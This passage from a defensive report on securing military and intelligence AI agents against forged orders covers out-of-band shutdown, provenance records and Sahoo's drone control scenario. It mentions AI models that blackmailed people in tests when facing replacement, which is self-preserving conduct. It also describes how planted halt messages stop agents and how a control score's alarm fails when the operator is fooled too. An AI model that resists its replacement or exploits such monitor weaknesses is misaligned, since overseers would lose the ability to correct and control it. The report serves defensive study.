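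Hayum and colleagues suggest having a human review untrusted data before an agent acts on it, arguing that people are, for now, considerably harder to manipulate than models. That is plausible for crude planted commands but less convincing for a well-made false report, as the letter in the briefcase showed.

For a few serious orders, the reviewer can confirm the message through a second channel, by calling the supposed sender on a number from the headquarters' own list, never one given in the message. This is the best remaining check against a stolen account, and it works on notices of replacement as well as orders. An opponent might jam the second channel, so the staff need to decide beforehand what the agent does with an unconfirmed order. If it always waits, jamming can block a genuine order, but if it always goes ahead, jamming can get a forged one through. The staff should decide based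 on which mistake would be worse for that kind of order.

### Shutdown that doesn't depend on the agent

The safest way to shut down an agent is to have staff stop its program and cancel its access from a computer that the agent can't control. Sahoo recommends this approach for every restriction in his framework. Software outside the agent would take its tools away, so the agent would have no instruction to argue with or reinterpret. Since staff don't need the agent's cooperation, they can tell it to keep working if it receives a request to stop, and to report the request. An opponent would then have little reason to forge one.

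The mechanism needs its own protection, or the opponent will forge a message to the administrator instead. This is a smaller problem, because a handful of administrators can use two signatures and a telephone call for something that happens a few times a year.

A headquarters could also keep its plans to replace the agent out of any mailbox or database the agent can search. If genuine plans never appear in the agent's inputs, any plan it finds there is either a forgery or a staff mistake, and the agent should report it either way. Staff can still have the agent prepare a handover by sending it a signed order that leaves out the reason.

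Keeping retirement news from the agent conflicts somewhat with giving it a dated list of planned retirements to check news stories against. The agent can use the list to spot false notices, but it also learns of genuine retirements. Withholding the news avoids this but leaves the agent with nothing to check a forgery against, and it can't hide news as public as the Pentagon's order to remove Claude. The list seems the better choice for a model that has not reacted badly to the prospect of its own replacement in tests, and withholding the news seems better for a model that nobody has tested.

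The remaining measure is training. Newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test. But training a model to accept shutdown could also make it easier to stop with a forged order, and planted halt messages already stop several current models. Developers should therefore also train such a model to check where a shutdown request came from, and give it the means to do so.

### Tracing what a deceived agent has touched

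Someone may discover the forgery weeks later, after other people have used the agent's work. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Melissa Graves (2026), who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, argues that agencies should prepare for this as they do for human spies. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency's analysis software would include AI co-workers to help draft key judgements. Graves compares such an agent to an insider like Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for over two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. The agent has legitimate access and influences what others believe, and its employer can't easily see how it reaches its conclusions.

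Graves proposes an AI counterintelligence officer who works for the agency rather than the company that supplies the model, since the company can repair its model but can't recall an intelligence estimate. The officer would track which data each agent had used and which products it had helped to shape, and would look for agents that behaved differently when the stakes were high. Agents would also need regular re-vetting, as cleared staff do. If an agent proved unreliable, the agency would work out which judgements to reopen.

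Her main concern is a model that goes wrong by itself. An agent deceived by a forgery is more like the London officers who believed Lauwers's radio messages than like Hanssen. It is doing its job with bad information, so investigating its loyalty would miss the cause. The records she asks for would be just as useful in this case, because staff could use them to trace the forgery from the notebook page to the summary, the morning briefing and any orders based on it. If every product fed into three others, the error would reach 120 products in four steps ($3+9+27+81$), too many to find from memory.

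To support such a search, the records would have to show every item in the agent's context, every tool it used and everyone who received its output. Hayum and colleagues add that nobody should be able to alter the records. An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so investigators can't rely on simply repeating the incident. They can't copy a human officer, but Graves notes that staff can copy an AI agent and test it at scale. Investigators could run the copy many times with the forged page and many times without it, and see how much the page changed the answer.

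The two proposals imply different periods for keeping records. Hayum and colleagues suggest that AI developers and cloud companies keep data on agents' behaviour for at least 30 days, for example, to balance security against customers' privacy. Graves imagines officials discovering a distortion after six months. An intelligence staff would need to keep its own records for at least that long.

### Sahoo's river crossing

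Sahoo's framework combines several of these defences, and he illustrates it with eight drones watching a contested river crossing. The framework scores human control over the agents from 0 to 1 on six measures and takes the lowest as the overall score. As the score falls, software outside the agents restricts them, first to actions they can reverse and eventually to a preset safe behaviour.

In the scenario, an enemy feeds in false sensor data after 23 minutes, and three agents conclude there is an important target near the crossing. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the agents to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score drops to 0.58. She then orders a "belief reset", in which the agent returns its disputed conclusions to neutral and rebuilds them from approved sources. The system warns the other agents about the false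 feed, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

Resetting an agent built on a language model could be quite simple. If the records of origin were good enough to identify the forged item and any notes that depended on it, staff could start a new session without them.

All the numbers in the scenario are invented, and Sahoo says that the measures still need calibrating against real data. One of them has a weakness that matters for forgeries. It compares the agent's confidence in each important claim with the operator's and reports the largest difference,

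$$\max_k\left|c_k^{\text{agent}}-c_k^{\text{operator}}\right|.$$

If the false data also convinces the operator, the difference is close to zero and this alarm does not trigger. The alarm detects disagreement between the agent and the operator, so it is useful only when at least one of them is right.

Sahoo considers enemy attacks on the control system itself. False evidence that a genuine sensor is compromised could trigger a reset that erases correct information, and enough odd data could lower the score until the agents lose most of their freedom to act. A forged notice aimed at the safeguards in this way could disable an agent that would never have accepted the notice itself. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them slightly. Requiring a second source before any reset would also help.

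### Advice without test results

Official guidance is still at an early stage. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents, and CNAS submitted its recommendations in response. Those recommendations, the joint guidance from Australia and its partners, and the NCSC's advice on privileges are all consistent with the experiments on civilian agents, but none of them shows how well a protected military agent would resist forged messages.

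CNAS wants developers to test their defences against attackers who adapt, and Sahoo describes a military version of such a test. Before a force accepts an agent, its operators would write realistic instructions, including orders to abort a mission, and record exactly what they meant by each. A separate team would surround those instructions with false intelligence reports, spoofed sensor data and planted commands. Evaluators would then compare what the agent did with what the operators had meant. The team could easily add a forged notice of the agent's replacement, and run the test with each defence switched on and off to see which were worth keeping.
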